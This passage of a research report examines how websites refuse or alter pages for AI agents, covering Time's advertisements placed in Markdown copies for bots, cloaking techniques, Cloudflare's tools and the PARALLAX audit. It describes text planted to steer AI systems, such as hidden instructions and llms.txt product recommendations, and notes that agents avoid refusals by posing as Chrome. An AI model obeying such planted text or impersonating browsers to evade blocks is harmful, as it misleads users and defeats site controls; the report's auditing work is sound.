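The most specific target is a customer's account. Cloudflare already has a tool that identifies individual accounts, although it built the tool to stop fraud. Lee explains in *Announcing Cloudflare Account Abuse Protection* that the tool gives each account a Hashed User ID. When someone logs in, Cloudflare computes a hash of the username, a code that stays the same for that username on that site. Fraudsters can easily change their network address, but creating a convincing new account takes much more effort, so a site can use the code to follow suspicious behaviour across addresses. For example, it could block an account that has logged in from several countries in a day.

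In November 2026, Cloudflare introduced controls for what it calls personal agents, which carry out a person's instructions in a cloud browser or computer (*See the agents, set the terms*, 2026). According to AiSeek's *Cloudflare adds personal-agent analytics across security and account-abuse tools* (2026), records of logins and sign-ups now name the agent involved, and each account's page lists the agents that have acted for it. If an attacker uses an agent on someone's account, the site can write a rule against that account's Hashed User ID without affecting the agent's other users.

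That last feature addresses a problem with hosted agents, which may send requests for thousands of people from the same place. Cloudflare points out that blocking the whole platform after an attack also shuts out honest users "who just want to order pizza". *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the company's wider case that a site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a user who comes through an agent, just as if that user had visited directly. Otherwise, Cloudflare argues, the site bears the cost of disputed purchases and abused passwords.

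The design includes some privacy protection. Lee writes that Cloudflare doesn't log or store the username for this service. The code is also different on each domain, so two banks can't find their shared customers by comparing codes. This avoids the danger that most concerns Flanagan, that services could link one person's activities through the information exchanged to establish trust in an agent.

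The protection does little against the customer's own bank, which already knows the username. The agent can't withhold the code either, because Cloudflare computes it from the login. But when an agent reads a public savings page without logging in, Cloudflare has no username to hash, so it can't compute a code for a saver who is only comparing rates.

Cloudflare also lets sites pass account signals to their own servers for use in login and permission systems. A bank that received both the agent's name and the account could, in principle, add a rule that shows a different table of rates when ChatGPT's agent visits on behalf of a particular customer. Cloudflare describes the tool as a way to investigate and block abuse, and does not mention using it to alter pages.

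Targeting of this kind could increase the bank's gain, because the bank knows how much money the customer has and can pick the cases where a misleading page is most profitable. It would also reduce the chance of showing the altered page to an auditor almost to zero. An auditor who opened a test account and sent a verified agent to it would see the ordinary rates. To find the altered table, the auditor would need both the vendor and the targeted customer to cooperate.

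Agents may soon carry more information about their users. AiSeek reports that Cloudflare wants personal agents to preserve the user's context when they visit a site, and that this will require privacy-aware ways to transmit it. Cloudflare has also announced a coalition to take the work to standards bodies, according to Rijo. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*, reports that Cloudflare announced wallets and an optional identity for agents in August. A seller that offers a free trial has good reason to check whether a customer has already had one. A dishonest seller could use the same knowledge to remember which altered page had worked on that customer's agent.

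### Plain names, retaliation and records

Defenders of signed identity can reply that a site doesn't need it to cloak. SPLX's server relied on a plain name, and so did the publisher with the sponsored copy. This is a good reply about targeting. When exposure would do a site little harm, the name already gives it nearly all the certainty it needs, so a signature hardly changes its decision. The reply is weaker on auditing. Chen and colleagues could see the sponsored copy because the publisher accepted a copied name. If the publisher had required a valid signature, their sweep would have recorded an ordinary news page. They still recommend signed identity, mainly because sites refuse agents that can't prove their names far more often than they alter pages for them.

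A vendor that sites can identify also has some power to punish them. SPLX recommends verifying websites and banning known bad actors, as search engines do. A bank that disappeared from every savings comparison in ChatGPT could lose far more than it had gained from a few misleading answers. A credible threat of a ban raises L in the formula. If L rose from 50 to 5,000, the threshold would rise from about 0.98 to 0.9998, and a rule that relied on the name alone might no longer benefit the site.

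But the vendor can't punish anyone until it discovers the altered page, and its agent normally receives only one copy, with nothing to compare it to. Verified identity also lets the bank see which vendor might punish it. A ban by OpenAI could cut the bank off from hundreds of millions of users, while a small vendor's ban might go unnoticed. The threat may therefore protect large vendors' users and leave other vendors' agents as safer targets.

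Signed requests can help when something goes wrong. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, and asks who should pay if an agent exceeds its budget or buys something its user had forbidden. To answer, someone has to establish which parties were involved, what authority each had and what each did. If the bank keeps a signed request from OpenAI's agent, it has good evidence that the request was made with OpenAI's key. Nottingham reports little controversy about letting sites audit bots in this way, because people broadly accept that bots should be accountable.

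These records mostly protect the site. They help a bank show that an agent applied for an account. But a saver who received a misleading answer needs a copy of the page the agent received, which the vendor would have to save, and evidence of what the bank was showing people at that moment.

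## Documented cases of sites sending AI agents different content

Time magazine was the news publisher in Chen and colleagues' survey that sent a bank's sponsored copy to AI agents. Its executives have discussed the practice openly, and outside developers tested the site within days of the first report. Time's is the best-documented case of a working website altering pages for agents. For most other cases, the evidence is a company's description of its own product.

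### Time's ads for AI agents

Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* reported in June 2026 that Time had begun to block all AI bots except those on an approved list. The same month, Time started making a second copy of its pages in Markdown, a plain-text format without the design and images. Time hoped that these copies, which are easier for AI systems to read, would help it appear in more AI answers. On 28 July it began putting advertisements in them, according to The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026).

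The first buyers were Ally Bank, an online bank, and the Project Management Institute, a professional association. Mobian, an advertising technology start-up, converts the pages and generates each ad from the client's brief. Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* first reported the ads on 30 July and gave Time's reasons. Mark Howard, the magazine's chief operating officer, said that the site gets more visits from bots than from people on most days, and Time wants to earn money from them. Mobian's chief executive, Jonah Goodhart, argued that an ad shown to a person influences only that person, but "When you influence ChatGPT, you're influencing potentially all of ChatGPT."

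Digiday didn't explain how the site recognises an agent. In *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) worked this out by requesting the same pages under different names. Schmalbach (2026) published a similar test, *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, on 5 August, two days after Lane's.

| Name in the request | Lane's corrected result | Schmalbach's result |
|---|---|---|
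| Chrome | Ordinary page | Ordinary page |
| Googlebot | Ordinary page | Ordinary page |
| Bingbot | Ordinary page | Not reported |
| ClaudeBot, OAI-SearchBot, PerplexityBot | Markdown, some pages with ads | Markdown, some pages with ads |
| GPTBot, ChatGPT-User | Markdown, some pages with ads | Refusal |
| Claude-User | Markdown, some pages with ads | Not reported |
| Common Crawl's and Meta's crawlers | Refusal | Not reported |

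When Schmalbach loaded the ad-carrying pages as a human visitor, neither Ally Bank nor Mobian appeared in them. MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier* reports that The Register, a technology news site, reproduced these findings. MarTech also credits Schmalbach with discovering the practice, although Digiday and Lane had published earlier.

Time treats training crawlers and on-demand fetchers the same, but it treats Google differently. Lane suspects this is because Time fears a search penalty.

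Time's published policy doesn't match what its servers do. Its llms.txt file, which sets out terms for AI companies, allows OpenAI, Perplexity and two others, and disallows every other company, including Anthropic. Lane still received the Markdown copy and the ads under every Anthropic name.

### How the test client changed the result

Lane's first results were partly wrong. Lane had sent all the early requests with curl and received error 406 under the names GPTBot, ChatGPT-User and Claude-User. This suggested that Time refused training crawlers and live fetches and sold ads only on pages served to AI search crawlers. Lane then sent the same three names from a Python program and received Markdown and ads for all of them.

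Changing the headers and the HTTP version made no difference, so Lane inferred by elimination that the cause was the fingerprint of the encrypted connection, which the CDN company Fastly scores as part of its bot detection. Under this explanation, Fastly's system refuses a client that declares itself a bot if its connection settings look like those of a simple script, though the exact rule is unknown. The refusals Schmalbach recorded for GPTBot and ChatGPT-User match the result that Lane discarded, and the choice of client may have caused them too.

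A tester who makes this mistake reports a refusal when the site is actually sending an altered page. Lane now recommends repeating every comparison with a second, unrelated client.

Both developers also impersonated the agents from their own machines, so neither saw what the real ChatGPT-User receives. Howard's account provides some of the missing information. Marketing Brew's *Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents* reports that Time serves the ads to an approved list of about 70 agents and bots. Howard said that an agent can go on to the actual webpage after reading the ad, but in the developers' tests, a request under an agent's name returned only the Markdown copy.

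### What the ads contain

Lane found ads on about a quarter of the Markdown pages. Schmalbach found ads on list and section pages, including Time's "Best Inventions of 2025", but none on an ordinary health article. Each ad sits between the page's headline and its text.

The Ally ad begins with a line identifying it as sponsored content. It then gives a short description of the bank, two tables of facts with a column for sources, a list of claims about the brand, and seven questions with answers. It repeats the questions and answers in a format that search software can read directly, and ends with legal disclaimers. One question, "What bank is best for everyday spending and saving?", is very close to what a person comparing savings accounts might ask an agent. According to Lane, each answer names the advertiser first and is vague about its competitors.

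On the pages that carried an ad, the ad made up between 41% and 70% of the bytes. The Project Management Institute's ad was 20 kilobytes on pages of about 30 kilobytes, so an agent that opened one of those pages to read Time's reporting received about twice as much advertising as journalism.

Each request also produces a new random identifier, which lets Time and Mobian count every fetch as a separate showing of the ad. The links to Ally's website carry the same identifier. If an AI answer includes one of those links and a person clicks it, Mobian can connect the visit to the request that delivered the ad.

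It is less clear whether the ads work. Mobian, which makes the ads, also measures their effect. It asks AI search engines the questions in the ads and scores how visibly, favourably and accurately the brand appears in the answers. Lane and Schmalbach tested only what the site sends. Fast Company Middle East's *The next ad market may be built for machines* points out that an advertiser buys only a chance that some of the material will appear in an answer.

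Howard believes the effect lasts because AI systems store what they read. His evidence is that some Time articles get more visits from AI products than citations in those products, which he considers impossible unless the systems have kept the text. But a citation count that missed some answers would produce the same pattern.

### Why the label may not reach the user

Time labels every ad as sponsored and names the advertiser, although no rule requires it to. Lane credits Time for this but argues that the label is likely to get lost when an AI system processes the page.

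Many AI search systems split a page into chunks, often a few paragraphs long, and index each chunk separately. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves the chunks that match it best and passes them to the model. If a system cut the 20-kilobyte ad into 2-kilobyte chunks, the first chunk would contain the opening label and most of the others only the advertiser's text. Because the ad consists largely of questions that users are likely to ask, a chunk from the middle could easily be the best match. The model would then receive Ally's claims as a passage from time.com, with no sign that Ally had paid for it.

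Hidden comments in the page mark where each ad begins and ends, so a vendor could recognise the whole block before splitting the page. Lane notes that no vendor has said it does this. As a remedy, Lane proposes attaching information about the source to each chunk.

The argument is a prediction based on how retrieval systems usually work, and Lane did not trace an Ally claim into an actual answer. It is also stronger for search indexes than for live fetches, because when a user asks an agent to open one page, the model may read the whole text, including the label. The model could still omit the label from its answer, and Fast Company Middle East notes that no settled standard requires AI systems to tell users when sponsored material has affected what they read.

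### Perplexity's block and Time's defence

Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine and has a licensing deal with Time, objected within two weeks. Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’* reported in August that the company had stopped the ads from influencing its search index. Its communications chief, Jesse Dwyer, warned that publishers using "deceptive advertising like markdown ads" could lose standing in the index, including part of their trust score. Perplexity did not answer Digiday's questions about what it counts as deceptive or how the block works.

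Goodhart replied that the ads give a model current, sourced information from the brand, which the model can evaluate and then use or ignore. He argued that users get worse answers when models have incorrect information about a brand. In September, Howard called the format "the most transparent and cleanest way" to present the information to an AI crawler. He said that Time had met with Perplexity and compared the Markdown copy with the ordinary page, and that Time had not changed its position. He added that Perplexity's crawlers were visiting as often as before.

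The hidden markers and the label support Howard's claim that the ads are transparent to a crawler, but they don't help the person who reads the answer. The markers also create a commercial problem, which The Media Copilot raised in its interview with Howard. If a model can use them to separate the ad from the article, its vendor has little reason to keep the ad. Ally therefore benefits most when the AI system fails to recognise the ad or treats it as ordinary information. Robert Webster, a marketing consultant, told Digiday that a promotional claim could end up cited as neutral fact once the label was gone, though he didn't accuse Time of intending to deceive anyone.

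Perplexity's threat does not seem to have stopped the business. Le Fil IA's *Pourquoi les éditeurs ajoutent des publicités invisibles destinées aux agents IA* (2026) reported on 29 October that Time had held more than 30 meetings with interested brands and that several new advertisers were launching campaigns. The evidence is weak, because the French site's AI agents wrote the article from a story in The Information and published it without a human check. The article also dates the first ads to August, which can't be right if Digiday was reporting on them in July.

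OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to have taken a public position on ads in the Markdown copies that publishers serve to AI agents. Such ads can only work by influencing the agent's answer. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, but this refers to ads that it sells itself and displays separately from the answer.

In *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, Pachal (2026) describes links to sources as OpenAI's response so far to the question of disclosure. Links are a poor safeguard here because few people click them, and anyone who did click through to Time would not see the ad. Pachal cites a Pew finding that people clicked a link inside a Google AI summary on only 1% of visits.

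Pachal doubts that labels in the answer would help much either. In one study he cites, 86% of AI answers about products drew on at least one page with a commercial disclosure, so nearly every shopping answer would need a label. He thinks people who use an AI to research a purchase trust it to take commercial interests into account for them. His objection to labelling every answer is reasonable, but an AI system can discount Ally's claims as advertising only if a label in the content it receives identifies Ally as their source.

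### Oasy and other publishers

Time and Mobian say that Time was the first publisher to serve ads aimed at AI agents, but a smaller site may have done so earlier. The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (17 September 2026), an interview with Choy Travers, co-founder of the Amsterdam start-up Oasy, discloses that The Media Copilot had been running Oasy on its own site for several months. The Media Copilot therefore has a commercial interest in the format, which may affect its coverage of Time.

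Oasy's software detects AI bots on a publisher's site and adds a sponsored message to the page they receive. Human readers don't see the message. Publishers use the software for free, and advertisers pay per thousand times it shows their message to a bot. Travers compares the ads to a billboard beside a motorway and concedes that nobody can prove which sales they produce.

Travers also accepts that the practice resembles cloaking. His solution to lost labels is to keep each message and its disclosure together in a single chunk, so that an AI system can't take in one without the other. This should work better than a label at the top of a 20-kilobyte ad, though each vendor decides where its system splits a page. A model could also drop the disclosure when it summarises the chunk, which Travers considers the AI company's responsibility.

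The evidence for Oasy is weaker than for Time. It consists of the company's own account, The Media Copilot's disclosure and a test of the publisher software by a columnist for Fast Company Middle East. Lane and Schmalbach compared the pages that bots and people receive from Time, but none of the Oasy sources includes such a comparison.

Other organisations make separate pages for agents without selling ads in them. *The Two-Track Web Is Here* (2026), a blog post by the advertising company Playwire, reports that The Economist is building stripped-down versions in question-and-answer form. Winston Digital Marketing says its site checks the user-agent string of each request and sends known AI crawlers a Markdown file. According to Mobian data that Goodhart shared with Digiday, about 15% of brands have their own Markdown pages.

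Sites usually send agents a different version to make the content easier for machines to read. A faithful copy does the user no harm and may help, because an agent can process a short text faster. But a site that keeps the human and agent versions in separate files can update one and forget the other. A bank could leave last month's savings rate in its Markdown copy without meaning to mislead anyone.

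### Decoys and withheld content

Some sites alter pages to protect their content, but evidence from 2024 is mostly about sites refusing access to AI crawlers. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024), for example, studied robots.txt files and the blocking of AI crawlers by services such as Cloudflare, with a focus on visual artists. No case of altered pages from that year is as well documented as Time's. The lack of comparable documentation is only weak evidence that sites weren't altering pages, because altered pages are harder to notice than refusals.

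In March 2025, Cloudflare introduced AI Labyrinth, an optional tool for sites troubled by crawlers that ignore instructions to stay away. When Cloudflare suspects that a visitor is such a crawler, it adds hidden links to the page. The links lead to a series of AI-generated pages on scientific subjects unrelated to the site. A crawler that follows them wastes time and computing power. It also reveals that it is a bot, because a person would be very unlikely to click through several pages of irrelevant text.

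Cloudflare's own bot detection triggers the decoys, so a crawler can't escape them just by calling itself Chrome. Cloudflare says it spares ordinary visitors and verified crawlers, and keeps the decoy text factual to avoid spreading misinformation. Here a reliable identity protects an automated visitor from altered content. Cloudflare's description is good evidence of how it designed the tool, but it doesn't show how often an agent working for a person enters the maze by mistake. An on-demand fetcher that reads only one page would still get the real text, but a browsing agent that follows links through a site would be at more risk.

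Some marketers openly recommend withholding content from AI systems. In *Quick Tip*, published in May, King (2026) makes what he calls the case for cloaking for large language models. He warns readers not to try it on Google, whose rules forbid it, but observes that "ChatGPT does not have guidelines." He worries that a competitor can ask an AI to read and rewrite a page of original research.

King's method has two parts. First, the site owner moves valuable material, such as survey data, into a section that stays empty until a script fills it in. Most AI crawlers don't run scripts, so they receive the page with that section blank. As a precaution, the server also refuses to send the script to any client using one of 15 AI names. Second, the server sends those same clients a Markdown copy of the page, which loads faster. King says a site could also show ChatGPT extra text that people don't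 see, which he calls viable but doesn't propose.

The method is meant as a defense against copying, but it also affects people who don't intend to copy anything. King's list includes ChatGPT-User and Perplexity-User, which fetch pages when a user asks for them. If a bank used the technique on its table of fees, a saver's agent would receive a page that appeared complete, and it might report that the bank published no fees. King advises against hiding anything that a site wants AI answers to cite. He also admits that a determined competitor can get around the rule by identifying itself as Chrome, so the method works best against agents that identify themselves honestly. He provides working code but no figures for how many sites have adopted the method.

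### Deceptive pages

Deception is the hardest motive to document. SPLX's false biography and inflated résumé were demonstrations on test sites, and the parties in the best-documented commercial case dispute the intent. Perplexity calls Time's ads deceptive, but Time can point to its label and public statements, and neither Lane nor Schmalbach reported a false claim in the ads. The strongest complaint is that people who rely on the answers can't see who paid to influence them.

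Time was also unusually easy to investigate because it told reporters what it was doing and sent the ads to anyone who used a suitable client and copied an agent's name. A bank that wanted to give agents a false savings rate would have good reason to keep it secret and to avoid showing the rate to people imitating agents. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent sites that believe they can defend what they are doing.

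## How often declared agents are refused or shown something else

To measure how often sites treat agents differently, someone has to visit many sites both under an agent's name and as an ordinary browser, and compare the results. Chen and colleagues did this for 4,705 popular sites in October 2026 and published their results in November. About one site in five refused requests that carried the name ChatGPT-User, and about one in twenty sent different text.

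### Changing only the name

Two copies of a page can differ for reasons unrelated to agents. The site may rotate its headlines, treat the visitor's network as suspicious, or refuse any program that doesn't run scripts. Chen and colleagues' method, PARALLAX, holds these causes fixed. Their program copies Chrome's connection settings and headers, sends every request from the same network, and changes only the user-agent string. The strings include those of Firefox, three on-demand fetchers, five AI crawlers, two search crawlers, and a research bot that belongs to no known vendor.

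The program tests each site's home page and up to two other pages, skipping login, basket, search and legal pages. For each page, it makes 18 requests over a minute or two. The first and last requests are made as Chrome, as is a third at a random point in between. The rest use the other names in random order.

The differences between the first and last Chrome copies show how much the page changes by itself. The middle Chrome request measures false alarms, because the site has no reason to treat it differently from the other two. Chen and colleagues used half the sites to choose thresholds that would trigger a false alarm on no more than 1% of sites, and the other half to check those thresholds.

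A site counts as refusing the agent only if all three Chrome requests succeed and the agent's request gets an error, a block page, a challenge or no response within 25 seconds. This rule excludes sites that refuse Chrome from the test network, so the reported refusal rates are slightly too low.

### One page through the calculation

Suppose a bank's savings page has 404 words, including a six-word headline that changes on every visit. The bank sends agents the page without its last 40 words, which explain that the rate falls after twelve months. The calculation for this example is the one in PARALLAX.

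The program breaks each copy into every possible run of five consecutive words, so 404 words give 400 runs. The distance between two copies is the share of runs that they don't have in common:

```
distance = 1 − (runs in both copies / runs in either copy)
```

A new headline changes ten runs, because ten of them contain at least one of its words. The two browser copies therefore share 390 runs and together contain 410 distinct runs. The agent's copy has only 360 runs and shares 350 of them with each browser copy. Together, the agent's copy and either browser copy also contain 410 distinct runs.

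```
browser against browser = 1 − 390/410 = 0.049
agent against browser   = 1 − 350/410 = 0.146
excess over natural variation = 40/410 = 0.098
```

The main test used a threshold of 0.05, so the program would flag this page. If the agent's copy had been closer to one browser copy than the other, the program would have used that browser copy. The copy from the middle Chrome request would differ from the others only in its headline, which gives an excess of zero.

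If the bank instead kept the whole page and added a 12-word sentence praising the account, the excess distance would be 0.027, too small to flag. To catch such additions, the program also counts the words in sentences that appear in the agent's copy but in neither browser copy, then subtracts the number of words that normally change between visits. The agent's copy has 18 new words, and subtracting the six in the headline leaves 12. That exceeds the threshold of 8 words for stable pages, but the threshold rose to 16 for some pages that change a lot.

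Both measures would probably miss a bank that changed only its rate, from 4.1% to 4.9%. One changed figure affects five of 400 runs, and the program ignores a new sentence if most of its three-word runs also appear in the browser's copy. The program reads only text, so it also misses changes to images.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 1,480 pages of their own. It detected 97% of the alterations they had made and flagged none of the unaltered pages. But 30 of the 36 kinds of alteration added text. When they removed a tenth of a page, the smallest cut they tried, the method detected it only 42% of the time, so it is better at detecting inserted advertising than removed small print.

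The subtraction is still essential, because without it the audit could easily have counted rotating headlines as cloaking. If the program had flagged every difference in text, it would have flagged 7.2% of sites for the repeated Chrome request and 7.7% to 8.9% for the AI names.

### Results for popular sites

The sample came from the 10,000 highest-ranked domains on Tranco, a list of popular domains that researchers use. Many of these domains don't host ordinary web pages, and some belong to the same site, which left 4,705 sites. The table gives the percentage of these sites that refused each name or altered at least one page for it when the requests came from a university campus. The last column gives refusals on a home broadband line, for the home pages of a smaller sample.

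| Name in the request | Refused | Altered | Refused, home line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, repeated | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.8% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% | 13.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% | 16.0% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% | 21.0% |
| Googlebot (copied name) | 21.6% | 5.3% | 16.3% |

Switching the user-agent string to Firefox's barely changes how sites respond, so a change of string doesn't by itself cause refusals. Sites refuse ChatGPT-User much more often than an unfamiliar bot name, which suggests that about three quarters of its refusals depend on that particular name. They refused a copied Googlebot name about as often as ChatGPT-User, and 23.1% refused the default name of a common Python download library, so they aren't singling out AI. They seem to refuse any automated name they recognise, which now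 includes the names of AI agents.

Altered pages are much rarer than refusals, and most have little to do with AI. For ChatGPT-User, 4.6% of sites were flagged as serving altered pages. False alarms would account for about 0.9 percentage points of that, and sites that alter pages for any unfamiliar bot would account for another 2. That leaves 1.7 points attributable to the ChatGPT-User name. The same subtraction leaves only 0.3 points for Claude-User.

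When Chen and colleagues fetched the flagged pages again four to five days later, 98.6% of the refusals and 90% of the alterations for AI names recurred. Most of them therefore reflect settled rules rather than temporary faults. All the tests took place within about a week, so they can't show whether refusals are becoming more common.

Refusal also varies by industry. In the sample, 37% of travel sites, 29% of online shops and 23% of finance sites refused on-demand fetchers, compared with 12% of software and documentation sites. If the saver's five banks behaved like those finance sites, an agent that couldn't prove its name would typically have to leave one of them out of the comparison.

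### Cloudflare, Akamai and less popular sites

Two intermediaries, Cloudflare and Akamai, serve about half the sites but account for 75% of the refusals of requests made under AI names. The usual response is status code 403 ("forbidden"), while 3.9% of refusals carry code 402, which asks for payment.

Among sites on Akamai, 45% refused ChatGPT-User and 32% refused the unknown bot, as expected from a general defence against bots. Among sites on Cloudflare, 27% refused ChatGPT-User but only 0.9% refused the unknown bot. Chen and colleagues infer that Cloudflare's rule targets AI names specifically. A new agent with an unfamiliar name could pass that rule until Cloudflare added that name to its list.

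Many sites don't distinguish between an agent answering someone's question and a crawler collecting training data. Of the 1,522 sites that refused at least one AI name, 726 refused all eight names tested, 350 refused only training crawlers, and 16 refused only on-demand fetchers.

The distinction between training crawlers and on-demand fetchers is clearer on less popular sites. Chen and colleagues also tested 2,047 sites ranked between 10,000 and one million. About 20% to 22% refused the training crawlers, nearly as many as among popular sites, but only 8% to 11% refused the on-demand fetchers. Among the half of the sample served by Cloudflare, 25% refused GPTBot and 9% refused ChatGPT-User. A default setting that blocks training crawlers would produce this pattern, even if most site owners had never thought about agents.

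Cloudflare announced separate controls for search, agent and training traffic in *Your site, your rules* (2026). Since 15 September, sites new to Cloudflare have blocked agents by default on pages that show ads. The agent category in Cloudflare's changelog (2026) includes both chat fetchers and agents that use a browser. This default took effect a month before the PARALLAX tests and applies only to new customers, so it probably had little effect on those results. It could soon affect agents more as new sites join, and an agent that proves its identity may still be blocked because the rule is meant for agents.

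### Refusing a name or refusing an impostor

A site that refuses a researcher using the name Claude-User may be blocking Claude itself or only its impersonators. To find out which, Chen and colleagues tried Anthropic's real fetcher on 180 pages that had refused them when they used its name. The fetcher retrieved 77% of the pages and skipped another 14% because of robots.txt or a similar opt-out. Sites blocked it from only 2%.

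The real Claude-User fetcher did best where general bot defences were strongest. It received 90% of the Akamai pages that had been refused to the copied name, and 80% of those on Cloudflare. It also received 95% of a comparison group of 60 pages that had been served to the copied name. If its 77% success rate on refused pages held across whole sites, it would fail to get pages from about 4% of popular sites rather than 17.7%.

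This is good evidence that most refusals target unproven claims of identity. It is less clear what sites accepted as proof, because the real fetcher used an IP address from Anthropic's published list and also ran different software from the researchers' program. Either could have influenced a site's decision. The test covered one vendor and 326 URLs, including pages that had accepted the copied name or responded to it with altered content. It can't show how sites treat other vendors' verified agents, or how often they reserve special content for them.

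It also didn't involve signatures, so it leaves open whether sites would respond to a vendor's signature as they do to Anthropic's addresses.

In one small measurement in August, the developer Zulwatha's *content-parity* (2026), a free tool for comparing what sites send to different visitors, requested pages from 300 sites with and without a Web Bot Auth signature. Beyond normal variation, the content differed on 9 of the 239 sites that could be compared. The use of challenges differed on 3 of 265. But the signing key belonged to the developer's own domain, which sites had no reason to know or trust. The result suggests that a signature from an unknown source changes little, but it doesn't show how sites would respond to OpenAI's signature.

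### What an honest name costs

An agent that can't prove its identity can often avoid being refused by posing as an ordinary browser. Chen and colleagues measured this on 1,028 sites that every version of their test could reach. When a simple program called itself Chrome instead of using an AI name, 61% of its refusals disappeared on the campus connection and 69% on the home connection.

The remaining refusals came from sites that turned the program away whatever name it used. About 10% of the sites that admitted a full Chrome browser refused the simple program even when it used Chrome's name. But an honest agent can still be refused when it uses a full browser. When the researchers changed only the full browser's name to ChatGPT-User, 19.3% of the sites refused it.

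*Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) found a similar effect without using any AI names. The researchers opened 10,000 popular sites in four browser set-ups. One was Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, running in headless mode, or without a visible window. Sites refused about 15% of visits in this set-up, compared with about 7% in the other three. Headless Chromium sends sites the name "HeadlessChrome". When the researchers changed this to "Chrome" and returned to 784 sites that had refused only the headless version, 75% let it in.

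Honest identification therefore mainly disadvantages small vendors, open-source agents and researchers. Anthropic can use its own name and still reach most pages, while a start-up running the same kind of fetcher on rented servers loses pages it could have reached by claiming to be Chrome. Chen and colleagues present the figure as a problem for verification to solve, not as advice to impersonate browsers.

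### Robots.txt and what sites enforce

A site's robots.txt file does not reliably show whether the site will serve a vendor's agent. In the PARALLAX tests, 88% of the refusals of on-demand fetchers came from sites whose robots.txt did not prohibit them. Of the sites that did prohibit a fetcher, 62% still sent it the page, so their rule works only if the vendor chooses to follow it.

By October 2024, some sites were already blocking AI crawlers that their robots.txt files did not name. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found that 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two Anthropic crawler names that month, and only 2% of those sites also named both in robots.txt. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) ran a similar test on news sites in *Is Misinformation More Open?*. About 17% of reputable sites blocked both Anthropic names, and nearly half of those also prohibited both in robots.txt.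 About 25% of reputable sites blocked ClaudeBot, as did a similar share of sites known for misinformation, but of the 56 misinformation sites that blocked both names, only one also prohibited both in robots.txt.

Studies that check only robots.txt therefore find much less blocking. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that 6.5% of sites prohibited ChatGPT-User. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) examined 569 start-up sites and found only one whose robots.txt blocked ChatGPT-User by name. Start-ups may well be more welcoming than other sites, but their robots.txt files can't show whether their CDNs block agents.

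Some owners may not know that their robots.txt conflicts with what their site blocks, because they write the file themselves and leave blocking to an intermediary. Cloudflare's *Say it once* (2026) introduced a tool in August that updates a site's robots.txt to match its blocking settings. Wide use of such tools would help vendors predict refusals, though it is hard to write a robots.txt rule that admits the real ChatGPT-User and refuses impostors.

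### Have refusals increased?

In the PARALLAX tests, 27.8% of popular sites refused ClaudeBot, compared with 14% in the 2024 study. Refusals have probably increased, but the size of the increase is unknown because the two studies counted differently. The earlier study counted only sites that blocked both Anthropic names, and its total included sites that had refused the researchers' browser under any name. Excluding those sites from the total would raise the 2024 figure to about 17%.

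Two other counts from September 2026 found similar rates, with weaker controls. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan et al., 2026) tested the sites of 555 merchants with a little-known agent that gave its real name. On 18.9% of the sites, neither a simple program nor a headless browser could read the home page. The share was 29% for retailers and 43% for travel companies, though the sample included only 35 travel companies.

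The researchers didn't repeat the visits as an ordinary browser, so the count includes sites that were down or that refused every automated visitor. They made that comparison for some large merchants. Three of the four they studied closely refused the declared agent, but all three allowed an AI assistant working in a person's own browser.

A census of 50,000 domains, published on the personal site veda.ng, found that 21.1% of the domains whose robots.txt allowed AI crawlers refused them anyway. This census also lacked a browser comparison. Its figure of about three in five sites turning away ChatGPT's fetcher includes dead and parked domains as refusals, so it shouldn't be taken at face value.

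### What the altered pages contained

Most alterations in the PARALLAX tests were shorter or different versions of a page, and sites sent these to the unknown bot about as often as to AI agents. Ready-made pages for clients that don't run scripts appeared on 0.2% to 0.6% of sites when the request used an AI agent's name and on 0.1% when it used the unknown bot's.

Very few sites served text that was addressed to AI systems and absent from the browser's copy. A language model marked 177 sites as possible cases, but most were block notices and sign-in prompts. Chen and colleagues checked by hand and were left with four sites, or about one in 1,200. Two served documentation written for coding agents, one added an introduction for AI readers, and the fourth, Time, served its bank advertisement.

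Sites more often address AI systems in places that anyone can inspect. When the researchers' program identified itself as Chrome but requested Markdown, 19 sites returned text addressed to AI systems that was missing from their ordinary pages. Three of these sites tried to steer the model, including one where a company told AI assistants how to describe it. About 70 sites gave similar instructions in their public llms.txt files, such as which of their products to recommend.

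A page can also contain text that browsers receive but people can't see. *content-parity* found one such case among 281 pages. Firecrawl's home page, firecrawl.dev, contained an invisible sentence telling AI agents to follow the site's onboarding files. The site sent this sentence to every visitor, so comparing an agent's copy of the page with a browser's would not reveal it. A program would have to compare the page's code with what appears on the screen.

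### How the differences changed answers

To test whether altered pages matter, Chen and colleagues gave six downloadable AI models different copies of the same page. Each model wrote a three-sentence summary and answered a question about what the site offered. Another model judged whether a user would come away with materially different information. Two ordinary browser copies also led to different answers in up to 25% of cases, so the researchers subtracted that rate.

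| What the agent received | Extra material changes in answers |
|---|---|
| A refusal | 83 to 100 percentage points |
| A shortened page | 61 to 78 points |
| A substituted page | 31 to 60 points |

Refusals had the largest effect, but the test made the models answer from a block page. A real agent could report the refusal or look elsewhere. The results for shortened pages are more worrying because those pages look normal. These figures cover only pages the method had already flagged, so they don't mean that most answers on the web are distorted. The models were smaller and older than those behind the leading agents in late 2026, which may handle incomplete pages differently.

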